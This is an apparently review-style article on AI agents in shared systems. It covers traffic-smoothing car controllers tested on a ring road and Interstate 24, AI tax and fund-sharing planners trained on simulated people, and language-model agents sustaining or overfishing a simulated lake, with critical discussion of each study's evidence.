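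The simplest controller, FollowerStopper, drives at a speed that an outside observer chooses and slows down only when safety requires it. When the car ahead pulls away, the controlled car lets a gap open, then uses it to absorb the next slowdown without braking much. In another run, a trained human driver tried to do the same by watching the speedometer. In the last run, the car calculated a suitable speed from its own average over the previous 38 seconds, roughly one lap.

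| Method | Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (events per car per km) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowerStopper | 3.31 → 0.64 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| Trained human | 2.36 → 1.19 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| Car using its own average speed | 3.85 → 1.74 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

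Fuel use fell by 22% to 43%. None of these methods used machine learning, and a human driver using a speedometer achieved a good part of the benefit.

The table somewhat overstates the methods' benefits, because it compares the period when the wave first appeared with the best controlled period, and each method had only one run. FollowerStopper's best result came at 7.5 m/s. When the researchers raised the target to 8 m/s, slightly faster than the traffic could go, the wave returned and fuel use rose to 17.7 litres. The researchers had also told the other drivers to emphasize catching up whenever a gap opened. This kept those drivers from smoothing the traffic themselves, which made the controlled car's effect easier to isolate, but it probably also made the waves worse than they would have been with more relaxed drivers.

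Still, the basic effect looks real. When the trained human went back to driving like everyone else, fuel use for the whole ring rose from 17.0 to 21.6 litres, almost exactly its original level.

### From hand-written rules to learned ones

Stern and colleagues' result encouraged others to test whether a car could learn to calm traffic. In *Flow*, Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) connected traffic simulators to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that the pricing programs also used. They simulated single-lane roads, multi-lane roads and intersections under what they call mixed autonomy, the long period in which only some vehicles are automated. With 5–10% of cars under learned control, average speed across all cars was at least 40% higher than with human drivers alone. On a single-lane ring, a small neural network eliminated the waves, even at traffic densities it hadn't trained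 on.

Later work simulated a stretch of Californian freeway, calibrated to the real one. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports that controlling 10% of the cars cut average fuel use by 25% without reducing the number of cars that got through. But the researchers triggered the traffic waves artificially, using a low speed limit at the end of the road to start each slowdown, which the simulated drivers then amplified.

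### Training on recorded drives

For the Nashville test, the team trained its controllers in a one-lane simulator, because a full simulation of the motorway, Interstate 24, would have run slowly and needed a lot of calibration. They drove an instrumented car along a 14.5-kilometre stretch of the motorway and recorded its speed and its distance from the car ahead. In the simulator, the first car replays one of these drives exactly. A controlled car follows it, followed by 24 cars whose simulated human drivers obey the Intelligent Driver Model.

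This shortcut is sensible because drivers mostly react to the car in front, so waves travel backwards and the controlled car can do little about traffic ahead of it. The simulation of human drivers is less well supported. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) uses settings chosen to make waves grow at any speed below 18 m/s (about 65 km/h). Real drivers do make waves grow, but these settings partly determine how much there is for a controlled car to fix.

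In training, the program lost points for the fuel that it and the 24 cars behind it burned, for hard braking or acceleration, and for leaving too much or too little space. It could see its own speed, the speed and distance of the car ahead, and suggested speeds for points up to a kilometre down the road. A central server calculated these suggestions from traffic data about three minutes old. Lichtlé and colleagues trained the program on four drives with many waves and tested it on six others, in a line of 200 cars. They also tested whether the benefit would last when cars changed lanes, using a model of how often real drivers on this motorway cut in.

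| Simulated gain in miles per gallon | 10% controlled | 10%, with lane changes | 4% controlled | 4%, with lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly free-flowing drive | 7.3% | 8.4% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Drive with many stop-and-go waves | 29.0% | 18.6% | 20.0% | 15.4% |
| Average of all six drives | 16.6% | 13.8% | 11.1% | 9.2% |

The 15.4% that Lichtlé and colleagues emphasise is a gain in distance per gallon, which means about 13% less fuel, although they call it a cut in energy consumption. It comes from the drive that left the most room for improvement. On that drive, 5% fewer cars got through, because the controlled cars leave larger gaps.

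Jang and colleagues also simulated a bottleneck, where fuel economy improved less. Their learned controllers raised it by between 1% and 8%, and the version labelled as deployed raised it by about 3%. More cars got through the bottleneck than without control, so whether smoothing reduces road capacity seems to depend on the situation.

### What changed before the cars went out

A learned program can respond badly to situations it was not trained on, so the team added simple rules to override it. If, by a deliberately cautious estimate, the car would reach the one ahead within six seconds, one rule made it brake as hard as the program's limits allowed. If the gap grew beyond 120 metres or six seconds of driving, whichever was larger, another rule made the car speed up. Lichtlé and colleagues added a further safety layer for real vehicles.

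The team also developed a second controller, which sets the target speed for the car's adaptive cruise control instead of commanding acceleration directly. The manufacturer's system then keeps a safe distance. This controller has somewhat less control over how the car responds to a traffic wave, but it is much easier to install in a hundred cars.

Before the main test, the researchers tried four cars on the same motorway. They replayed the recorded drives in the simulator, and the results suggested that it matched reality closely. This was a useful check on the controlled cars, but a test with only four shows little about the traffic behind them. According to *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (2026), the researchers also used results from Samaei and colleagues in their preparations, who had calibrated a more complete traffic simulation of this stretch with data from roadside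 detectors and from vehicles in the traffic.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

The test ran during the morning rush hour on five days in the week of 14 November 2022, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023). The researchers expected controlled cars to make up 1–3% of traffic. They measured the effect using I-24 MOTION, a 4.2-mile stretch of the motorway with 276 cameras on tall poles, described in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025). Software turns the video into a path for every vehicle, so the researchers could see how the test affected drivers who were unaware of it.

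In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) followed one of the hundred cars through one wave. The car's controller was designed by hand rather than learned. It used the lowest of three accelerations: one that was safe, one that would bring the car to its target speed, and one that anticipated what the driver ahead would do.

The variance of speeds was 19.6 m²/s² among cars up to 1,400 metres ahead of the controlled car and 9.4 m²/s² among cars up to 400 metres behind it, a drop of 52%. In a lane without a controlled car, the wave continued through the same part of the road. The effect was strongest close to the controlled car and began to fade after about 600 metres. The variance among all cars up to a kilometre behind was only 22% lower than ahead, and among all cars up to 1,400 metres behind it was 5% higher.

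Squaring the standard deviations that Stern and colleagues reported for the ring gives variance cuts of 75% to 96% for their three methods, so the motorway car did noticeably worse, even over the distance where it worked best. But it still worked on a four-lane road full of commuters and lorries, which few people would have taken for granted from the ring experiment, where one car calmed twenty others. The main weakness is that this is a single wave, and the 52% has no margin of error. Cars ahead and behind also met the wave at different times and places, so it may have been weakening anyway. Comparison with the other lane partly guards against this, but Hayat and colleagues compared the lanes by looking at diagrams and didn't calculate a difference.

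Real driving caused problems that the simulator had left out. The driver could engage the controller only above 20 miles per hour, and a car cutting in closely could switch it off. When traffic was too slow to re-engage it, the driver followed the computer's suggested speeds manually while a researcher in the passenger seat read the screen. The front sensor stopped detecting the car ahead several times, and the program needed an extra rule to keep the controlled car from falling further and further behind.

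*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley team's own account, reports energy savings of 15–20% around the cars running the learned controllers. The researchers estimated energy use from the camera data with a model of fuel consumption, and the summary gives no margin of error for this figure either. The result is hard to compare with the 9% average gain that Lichtlé and colleagues got in simulation with 4% of cars controlled, because the simulated figure covers all 200 cars in the line, while the field figure covers only cars near a controlled one and leaves out those too far away to benefit. The controllers seem to have saved energy on the motorway as they did in simulation, at least locally, but this doesn't show that the motorway as a whole used 15% less fuel.

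### What the ring left out

On a ring road, the controlled car follows the same drivers whose speeds it has just smoothed, so its task gets easier with each lap. On a motorway, new stop-and-go waves keep arriving from further ahead, and the drivers behind can change lanes or leave at the next exit. This may be why the effect faded with distance, and it is a reason to expect any ring experiment to overstate the benefit.

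One car in 21 is nearly 5% of the traffic, a larger share than the team expected controlled cars to make up on Interstate 24. If each controlled car calms about 600 metres of its own lane, covering all four lanes of the short camera stretch in one direction would take about 45 evenly spaced cars at the same time, nearly half of the test fleet.

Lane changes are a harder problem because the controlled car partly causes them. It needs a gap to absorb a wave, and in rush hour drivers from the next lane often move into gaps. Stern and colleagues had already identified this as the central difficulty for multi-lane roads. In the simulations, lane changes reduced the average gain only moderately, and they increased it on the two calmest drives. But the lane-change model describes drivers who hadn't yet adapted to such cars, and the five mornings of the field test gave commuters little time to do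 so.

The number of cars on a ring never changes, but on a motorway more cars can arrive than can get through. On the German motorways that Treiber and colleagues studied, congestion formed near lane closures, junctions and uphill stretches. Smoother driving can't remove a queue caused by too many cars, and even the car that Hayat and colleagues followed eventually caught up with the slowest part of the wave and had to brake. A smoother commute may also bring more people onto the road. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that automated fleets could cut American fuel consumption by as much as 40% or raise it by as much as 100%, once such changes in travel are included. None of the simulations or road tests described here could detect this kind of effect, because all of them took the number of people who want to drive as given.

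## AI planners trained on simulated people and tested on real ones

Three other research projects built AI systems that set the rules for everyone else, rather than acting as one participant among many, as a pricing program or a self-driving car does. These systems choose tax rates or decide how to divide a common fund, and people then respond as they like. Economists call designing such rules mechanism design, and whoever sets them a social planner.

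Training a planner directly on people would take far too many games, so researchers train it on simulated people first. Inaccuracies in how the simulated people behave matter a great deal, because a planner gets its results largely through how others respond. In the AI Economist, a project on taxes, the simulated people learned from scratch to maximise their own reward. In the other two projects, Raphael Koster of Google DeepMind and his colleagues fitted the simulated people to recordings of real people playing.

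### A tax planner and four workers

Zheng, Trott and colleagues built a small world called Gather-Trade-Build for *The AI Economist* (2022). Four or ten workers move around a map, collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for income. More skilled workers earn more from the same work. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

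Each worker learns by reinforcement learning to maximise

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

where C is the money she has after tax and L is the labour she has done. The constant η is above zero and sets how quickly extra money loses its value to her. Nobody programmed the workers to specialise, but low-skilled workers learned to gather and sell materials while high-skilled ones built. They also learned to lower their tax bills by shifting income between years. For example, suppose the first 10 coins of income are tax-free and the rate above that is 50%. A worker who earns 20 coins one year and none the next pays 5 coins in tax, but one who earns 10 in each year pays nothing.

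The planner learns at the same time. In the main version, its reward is equality multiplied by productivity, which is total income before tax. Equality falls as the Gini coefficient rises. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person in a large group has everything. Multiplying equality by productivity builds in a value judgement about how much income to give up for equality. For example, this planner would favour a tax that raised equality from 0.5 to 0.6 even if total income fell by almost a sixth.

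Learning at two levels is unstable because each change in tax rates changes which actions are most profitable for the workers, and their response changes which rates are best. High costs early on can also discourage workers from exploring before they have learned to earn money. Zheng and colleagues therefore began training without taxes and phased them in, but the planner's reward still swung widely early in training.

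Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of income and how strongly incomes respond to tax (their elasticity). The formula assumes that each person makes a single decision about how much to work and doesn't trade with anyone. In an economy that simple, the planner set nearly the same rates as the formula, which is good evidence that the training method works. In one layout of Gather-Trade-Build with four workers, the planner beat the Saez taxes by 12% on equality times productivity. A second planner, rewarded for a measure of welfare that gives poorer workers more weight, beat them by 8%.

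Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) explain in an earlier version of *The AI Economist* that they searched for the elasticity that made the formula perform best, so their choice of elasticity didn't put it at a disadvantage. But they applied the formula to a world with trade and tax planning, which it leaves out. The 12% measures how much those omissions matter among four simulated workers, and Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions aren't meant for real economies.

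Zheng and colleagues claim that their method escapes the Lucas critique, the warning that past data can mislead us about a new policy because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Their simulated workers do adapt to each new tax, but this only helps if real people would adapt in the same way. Zheng and colleagues defend the assumption that workers are rational by arguing that taxes involve high stakes and repeated decisions, which give people a reason and a chance to learn.

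The team did test an earlier planner on people. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that more than 100 crowdworkers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk controlled the simulated workers. With AI workers, that planner's taxes had improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over the comparison taxes, including Saez's. With people, they only about matched the Saez taxes on that trade-off, though they did better on the measure that gives more weight to low incomes. The planner's main advantage did not appear with people, but a trial this small could have missed a modest gain.

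The researchers' paper describes substantial differences between how people and the AI workers behaved, although the magazine also reported that the taxes led people to play much like the AI workers. The planner's taxes were therefore usable with people, but the trial doesn't support the claim that rational AI workers can substitute for people.

### Four players and a shared fund

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used a much simpler game and had people judge the result by voting. In each round, four players receive coins. Each decides how many to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then determines each player's share. One player always starts the round with 10 coins, and in the unequal versions the other three start with fewer.

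Suppose the other three players get 4 coins each. The rich player puts 5 of her 10 coins into the fund, two of the poorer players put in all 4, and the last puts in nothing. The 13 coins in the fund grow to 20.8. The table shows how many coins each player has at the end of the round, including those they kept, under three ways of dividing the fund.

| Player | Equal shares | In proportion to coins contributed | In proportion to fraction of own coins contributed |
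|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, gives 5 of 10 | 10.2 | 13.0 | 9.2 |
| Poorer, gives 4 of 4 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Poorer, gives 4 of 4 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Poorer, gives 0 of 4 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With equal shares, the player who gave nothing ends up with 9.2 coins, but he would have had only 6.8 if he had given everything. This rewards free riding, and in the experiments contributions declined over time. Under the second rule, players get back 1.6 coins for each coin they contribute, so everyone has a reason to contribute, but the rich player stays far ahead.

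The third rule rewards the poorer players for giving all they have, but the rich player ends up with 9.2 coins when she could have kept 10 by giving nothing. If she stops contributing, the fund shrinks to 12.8 and the two generous players get 6.4 each instead of 8.3. Koster and colleagues saw some of this tension among real players. Under this rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more, while the rich player's contributions stayed flat.

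### Training a planner to win votes

To find a rule that people would prefer, the researchers first built simulated players from pilot games with about 4,000 participants. Each was a neural network with a memory of the game so far, trained to predict from everyone's coins, contributions and payouts how many coins a real person in that position would contribute next. It gave a probability for each possible number of coins, so it could reproduce some of the variation between people as well as their average behaviour.

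The simulated players also needed a way to vote. In the pilots, votes depended mostly on how much a rule paid a person relative to the coins she had started with. The researchers set the probability of preferring rule A to rule B at

p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(a − b)))

where a and b are the payouts from the fund under each rule, divided by the player's coins per round and added up over ten rounds. If rule A pays someone with 4 coins per round an extra 4 coins over the whole game, she votes for it with a probability of about 0.80.

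In a tournament among the simulated players, the third rule in the table was the strongest of the hand-written ones. The researchers then trained the planner to win as many simulated votes as possible against that rule.

New groups of people played ten rounds under the planner's rule and ten under a rival, in varying order, and then voted on which to use for a final set of paid rounds. The planner's rule won 66% of votes against equal shares, 61% against shares in proportion to coins, and about 55% against the third rule. When the rich player had 10 coins and the others had 2 each, the planner's rule had no reliable advantage over the third rule.

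The winning rule is a variation on that rival. It also pays people according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half. In the example, the free rider would get nothing, and the rich player would be right at that threshold. The rule probably makes a token contribution less attractive to her.

Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players for about an hour to act as referees, and offered them £2 for every vote they won. In games where the poorer players had 4 coins, 63% of voters preferred the AI's rule to the human referee. The referees rewarded poorer players too little for giving generously and were less willing than the AI was to give the rich player a low payout. The AI had trained on far more games than the referees had, so this comparison is weak evidence of what experienced human policymakers could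 achieve.

### What the human data added

A further experiment tested whether fitting the simulated players to people had helped. The researchers trained a second planner in the same way, but with "rational" simulated players who adjusted their contributions each round towards whatever would pay them more. Both kinds of player voted by the same formula, derived from human data, so the planners' training differed only in how the simulated players contributed. When 736 new people tried both planners' rules, 57% of votes went to the planner trained on imitations of people.

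In unequal games, the planner trained on rational players had learned to neglect the rich player and pay out mainly to the three poorer ones, who had three of the four votes. Real rich players quickly stopped contributing and the fund shrank, which hurt even the poorer players, though the rule seemed to favor them. Training on human data mattered where people behaved differently from the rational model. When all players started with the same number of coins, the two planners did about equally well.

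This is the best evidence from the three projects that training on fitted players produces better rules, but it counts against only one kind of rational player, one that considered only the current round and assumed that everyone else's contributions would stay the same. The workers in the AI Economist learned to plan over ten tax years, so the experiment doesn't show that a planner trained on them would do as badly.

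Fitted players may also respond differently from real people when the planner tries a rule that nobody in the recordings played under, and the planner may exploit these errors. Koster and colleagues reduced this risk by testing early versions of the planner on people, adding those games to the data, and then refitting the simulated players and retraining the planner.

Winning votes is also a debatable goal for a planner because, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge, it may learn to serve a majority at the expense of a minority. The minority in their game was a single rich player, who had some protection because everyone needed her contributions, but a poor minority would have much less.

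### A pool that can run dry

In the voting game, players received new coins every round whatever they had done before. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a common-pool resource instead, which the players could destroy for good, as people can a fish stock. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, the planner offers some of it to each of four players, who decide how much to return and keep the rest as earnings. What they return grows by 40%:

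new pool = min(200, old pool − total offered + 1.4 × total returned)

If the players return about 71% of what they receive, the pool stays full. Together they can then keep about 57 units a round, or nearly 2,300 over the 40 rounds of the game. If they keep everything in the first round, they get 200 units and the game ends.

But an individual player can earn more by returning less. Suppose each player receives 50 units and they return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The 42 units returned grow to 58.8. If the planner divides the new pool equally, each player gets 14.7, including the two who returned nothing. If it divides the pool in proportion to what they returned, the first player gets 19.6, the last gets 39.2, and the other two get nothing. Those two then have nothing to return, so they can never earn another share.

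We can write both rules, and anything between them, as

offer to player i = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × c_i / (sum of all c)

where R is the size of the pool and c_i is what player i returned last time. Equal division is w = 1 and proportional division is w = 0.

*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes how the researchers built the simulated players. They recorded 537 games, some with the rules above at various values of w, some with random offers and some with a prototype planner. They then trained a neural network to predict the fraction of an offer that a person would return, from the offers, the size of the pool and what everyone had returned before. They saved many versions of the network during training and picked four that earned a lot under the hand-written rules and little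 under random offers. This was reasonable, but it means they didn't choose the simulated players solely for accuracy in predicting people's behaviour.

The planner then used reinforcement learning to maximise the total these simulated players kept over the game. Its reward didn't include equality. Finally, 160 groups of real people played, 40 under each rule.

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | All four players still active at the end | Inequality of earnings (Gini) |
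|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (w = 1) | 5% | 5% of games | about 0.1 |
| Mixed (w = 0.5) | 30% | 30% of games | about 0.1 |
| Proportional (w = 0) | 60% | none | just under 0.4 |
| AI planner | 65% | 55% of the games that lasted | just over 0.2 |

Koster and colleagues report that groups with the AI planner earned about 150% more than groups with the proportional rule, the best of the other rules. Inequality was low under the equal and mixed rules mostly because everyone earned so little before the pool ran out. The planner's advantage was that it combined high earnings with moderate inequality. It didn't reliably make the pool last longer than the proportional rule did, or reliably keep more players active than the mixed rule did.

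When players returned nothing, the planner usually cut them off for one to five rounds, then made a more generous offer that brought them back in. It was stricter when the pool was low and divided the resource more equally when the pool was full. The researchers confirmed this effect of pool size among simulated players by giving the planner false information about how much the pool held.

### A rule simple enough to explain

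The planner was a neural network, so players couldn't know what it would do next. Koster and colleagues tried to capture its behaviour in the formula above by letting w depend on the size of the pool. They tested many versions on the simulated players, and the best was

w = (R/200)^22

The exponent is so large that the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. A player who returned nothing last round gets less than a tenth of a unit when the pool holds 150 units, about 4 units when it holds 180, and about 15 when it holds 190. When the pool is full, every player gets 50. If the rule had returned to equal sharing earlier, its offers to excluded players would have been too small for them to take part properly.

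In a second experiment with people, players earned about as much in total under this simple rule as under the AI planner, and their earnings were more equal. Both did better than the proportional rule. Simulations had predicted this result, even though the simulated players were not trained on any games played under the simple rule. Predicting behaviour under a new rule is a harder test than matching recorded behaviour, and this success is the strongest reason to trust these simulated players. Koster and colleagues suggest that such a model could in theory evaluate any new mechanism, but they tried it only on ways of dividing the same pool among four people, so its accuracy beyond that is unknown.

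The researchers then fitted new simulated players to 990 games and trained a second planner. In a third experiment, with 80 groups per rule, this planner earned people more than the simple rule did, but again with more inequality. People clearly preferred the simple rule, rating it as fairer and easier to understand and saying they would rather play with it again. The instructions probably account for part of this preference, because players under the simple rule got a clear description of how it worked, while those under the planner learned only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible.

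A fourth experiment tested whether people would learn to get around the planner. Groups played three consecutive games, either with the second planner or with the proportional rule and a full explanation of how to sustain the pool. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule, so the planner became more effective as people gained experience, at least over about 80 rounds.

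### Small stakes and no way out

In the pool game, each unit a player kept was worth 0.8p, so a player who kept an entire first share of 50 units earned 40p. Sessions lasted 15 to 35 minutes. The voting game took 20 to 30 minutes and paid at most £8. People may be more forgiving of a planner that withholds a few pence than of one that withholds their wages. A household that loses its income for five rounds may also be unable to wait for the generous offer that follows.

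The longer-term predictions for the pool game come entirely from simulation. In games without a time limit, simulated players lasted an average of 271 rounds under the planner, 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under the equal rule. The results for the planner varied enormously, and no group of people played for nearly that long.

Players could not leave for another group with better rules, as a company or a wealthy taxpayer can. A rich player in the voting game could keep her coins, a mild form of leaving, and this alone made the rule trained on rational players fail. In the pool game, some people stopped responding, but the researchers excluded those games, about 10% of the total.

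The studies also left out most of politics. Players in one of them could vote between two rules, but they couldn't campaign, propose a third rule or lobby the people who had chosen the planner's goal. Players in the pool game couldn't talk to one another, although communication is one of the main ways real communities protect shared resources. The planners in Koster's studies also saw every contribution exactly, and workers in the AI Economist couldn't hide income, whereas real tax authorities have incomplete information and people can hide income from them.

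Later work has applied planners to larger questions, where testing is much harder. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by several of the same researchers, describes a version of the AI Economist for the Covid-19 pandemic. This version reproduced how governments responded strongly at first and then less so, and it proposed a policy that the model predicted would keep deaths down without reducing employment too much. Nobody can rerun the pandemic to test that prediction, and Tacchetti and colleagues accept that such results are only as valid as the model is plausible and well fitted to data.

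### Citizens without recorded games

Fitting simulated players to people takes a lot of data. Koster and colleagues needed hundreds of recorded games for the common-pool planner, and they would have to record new ones for a different game. Some newer projects use other kinds of simulated citizen. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the common-pool problem to a network in which each individual has a local pool. Its planner decides how to divide what each pool produces, but the individuals change their strategies based on local payoffs, not a record of human choices. This makes larger and more varied populations practical, but it brings back the assumption that failed when the rich players stopped contributing.

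Language models offer another way to avoid collecting data from new games, because they have already learned a good deal about how people talk and reason. *LLM Economist* (2025) uses them as the population in a study of mechanism design. But the success of Koster's planners isn't evidence that language models can stand in for people, because it depended on fitting the simulated players to choices that people had made in the same game, for money. Testing whether a tax schedule that works on language-model citizens also works on people would take a trial like the one Koster and colleagues ran, with new groups playing under the new rule and under a good hand-written one.

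## Fisheries with AI agents as harvesters and as managers

Koster and colleagues' shared pool resembled a simplified fish stock, because whatever players kept in one round could not grow back for the next. Fisheries are the classic example of a common-pool resource. In simulated fisheries, researchers have used AI agents as harvesters, which decide how much to catch for themselves, and as managers, which set a quota for the whole fleet. Both can fail by misjudging the people or programs around them, as a tax planner can, or by misjudging the fish stock.

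### How much a stock can yield

Simple fishery models often use logistic growth. Let N be the size of the stock, K the largest stock the water can support, r the yearly growth rate when fish are scarce, and H the year's catch. Then

N(t+1) = N(t) + r × N(t) × (1 − N(t)/K) − H(t)

A stock adds few fish when it is small, because it has few parents, and when it is near K, because food runs short. Growth is fastest at N = K/2, where it equals rK/4. This growth is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a fleet can repeat every year.

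Suppose K is 100, the stock is 50, and managers believe that r is 0.4. The stock should then grow by 0.4 × 50 × 0.5 = 10 a year, so they set a yearly catch of 10. If r is really 0.3, the stock can yield at most 7.5, and the same catch will destroy it. The decline is slow at first. The stock is 47.5 after one year, 36.9 after five and 18.2 after ten, and in the thirteenth year there aren't enough fish left to fill the quota. Until then the catch stays at 10 a year, so catch records alone would not show the decline.

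A fixed catch of 10 is risky even if r is 0.4. If a bad year pushes the stock down to 45, it grows by only 9.9, which is less than the catch, so it keeps shrinking. A quota that rises and falls with the stock is safer. If the fleet takes 20% of the stock each year, it still catches 10 when r is 0.4. When r is 0.3, the stock settles at 33 and the catch at 6.7, which is lower but sustainable.

The formula treats the catch as given. In the 1950s the economist H. Scott Gordon added the fishers' behaviour. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) summarises his result that open access lets competition use up the surplus the resource could have provided. As long as a boat earns more than it costs to run, someone has a reason to launch another, and nobody gains much by holding back alone.

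### Five fishers and a lake

Researchers considered putting software agents in this position long before language models. *Draining the Energy Commons* cites a 1993 argument by Turner that AI agents sharing a limited resource could reproduce the problem and that researchers should study it in AI testbeds. Perolat and colleagues later studied shared resource use with learning agents in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017).

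*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests language-model agents on this problem and lets them discuss it. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it does not recover. A run lasts twelve months, and all five agents use the same language model.

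Because the remaining fish double each month, the agents can take half the stock every month without depleting it. If five agents each take 10 tons from a full lake of 100, the 50 tons left grow back to 100. If one agent takes 20 tons instead, the total catch is 60, and the 40 tons left grow to 80. Another catch of 60 the next month leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons again, but only 40 are left, so they empty the lake.

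The greedy agent catches a little under 50 tons before the fishery collapses, when a full year of restraint would have given it 120. The other four could save the fishery in the second month by cutting their catch to 5 tons each, since the total catch would then be 20 + 4 × 5 = 40 tons, half of the 80 tons in the lake. But each of them would then catch only a quarter as much as the greedy agent.

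So an agent that trusts the others catches more by holding back, at least until the year is nearly over. If the other four each take 10 tons a month, an agent that takes all the remaining fish in the first month gets 60 tons and then nothing. But if the other four each ask for the whole lake, an agent that asks for 10 tons gets only 10, when asking for the whole lake too would get it about 20. The best choice depends on what an agent expects the others to do, which is why discussion might help.

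### Which models kept the resource alive

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the lake and on two other stories with the same mathematics, in which shepherds share a pasture and factory owners pollute a river. Each model played each story five times, for a total of fifteen runs. The table leaves out the Llama-2 models.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average catch per agent (maximum 120) |
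|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0–1.8 | 20–24 |

The order at the top means little, because GPT-4o succeeded in only one more run than Claude 3 Opus. The gap between these models and the bottom row is much clearer. Part of that gap arises because the agents make their first catch before their first discussion, so five agents that each start by taking 20 tons have emptied the lake before any of them can object. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), a later adaptation of the game, begins with a round of talk and warns agents when the stock falls below 40% of capacity, which gives models that overfish a better chance of sustaining the stock.

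When Piatti and colleagues removed discussion from the games played by the four most successful models, overuse rose by 22%. When the agents could talk, just over half of what they said was negotiation, and they usually agreed on a catch at or below the sustainable limit. Excuses and punishment together made up about 1% of the discussion.

Groups also survived four months longer on average when one added sentence told each agent that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink next month. Piatti and colleagues based the sentence on universalisation, the moral test of asking "What if everybody does that?" But it also contains the sustainable limit, already worked out, so an agent could follow it without considering the others. There is some evidence that arithmetic was the main obstacle, because how well a model chose a sustainable catch in a separate test explained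 92% of the variation in survival time.

*Kant-Q* (2026) builds the universalisation question into reinforcement learning. On a version of the same lake, its program learns one action for all five agents, so it only evaluates outcomes in which everybody does the same. Every agent catches the full 120 tons. But this removes the dilemma instead of solving it, because no agent can take more than its neighbours.

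Cooperation among the language-model agents was also easy to disturb. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three simulated months, then added a fifth that pursued only its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch fell from 66 to 35. In some runs, the four persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

### Do newer models do better?

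Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model. Each of the original models passed or failed as it had before. A newer model, DeepSeek-V3, did almost perfectly, catching 119 tons per agent. GPT-4o also kept the fish stock from collapsing for the full year, but its agents caught only 71 tons each, so they protected the fish partly by catching far less than they could have.

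Curvo and colleagues also mixed models within a group. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents could sustain the fishery alongside one GPT-4o-mini agent, which overfished in the first month and then accepted a lower limit after the others objected. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the fish stock lasted the year in one run out of three. With three, it never lasted beyond the first month. Persuasion evidently works on these models if the stock lasts long enough for the agents to negotiate.

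How the task is described also affects what the models do. Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish piles up and the agents have to remove it. The mathematics stayed the same, but most of the models that had destroyed the lake kept the house habitable for twelve months. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models work harder to avoid a loss, or that they have learned from their training data that housemates take turns at chores. Either way, a model's score on the lake doesn't measure its general restraint.

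*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested later models in a harsher version of the game. Each of the five agents needed 7 units a round, from its catch or its savings, or it dropped out permanently. The lake could supply 50 units a round, more than the 35 the group needed. In half of the runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and the simulation enforced those that passed.

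| Model | Lake survived, no laws | Nobody starved, no laws | Nobody starved, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

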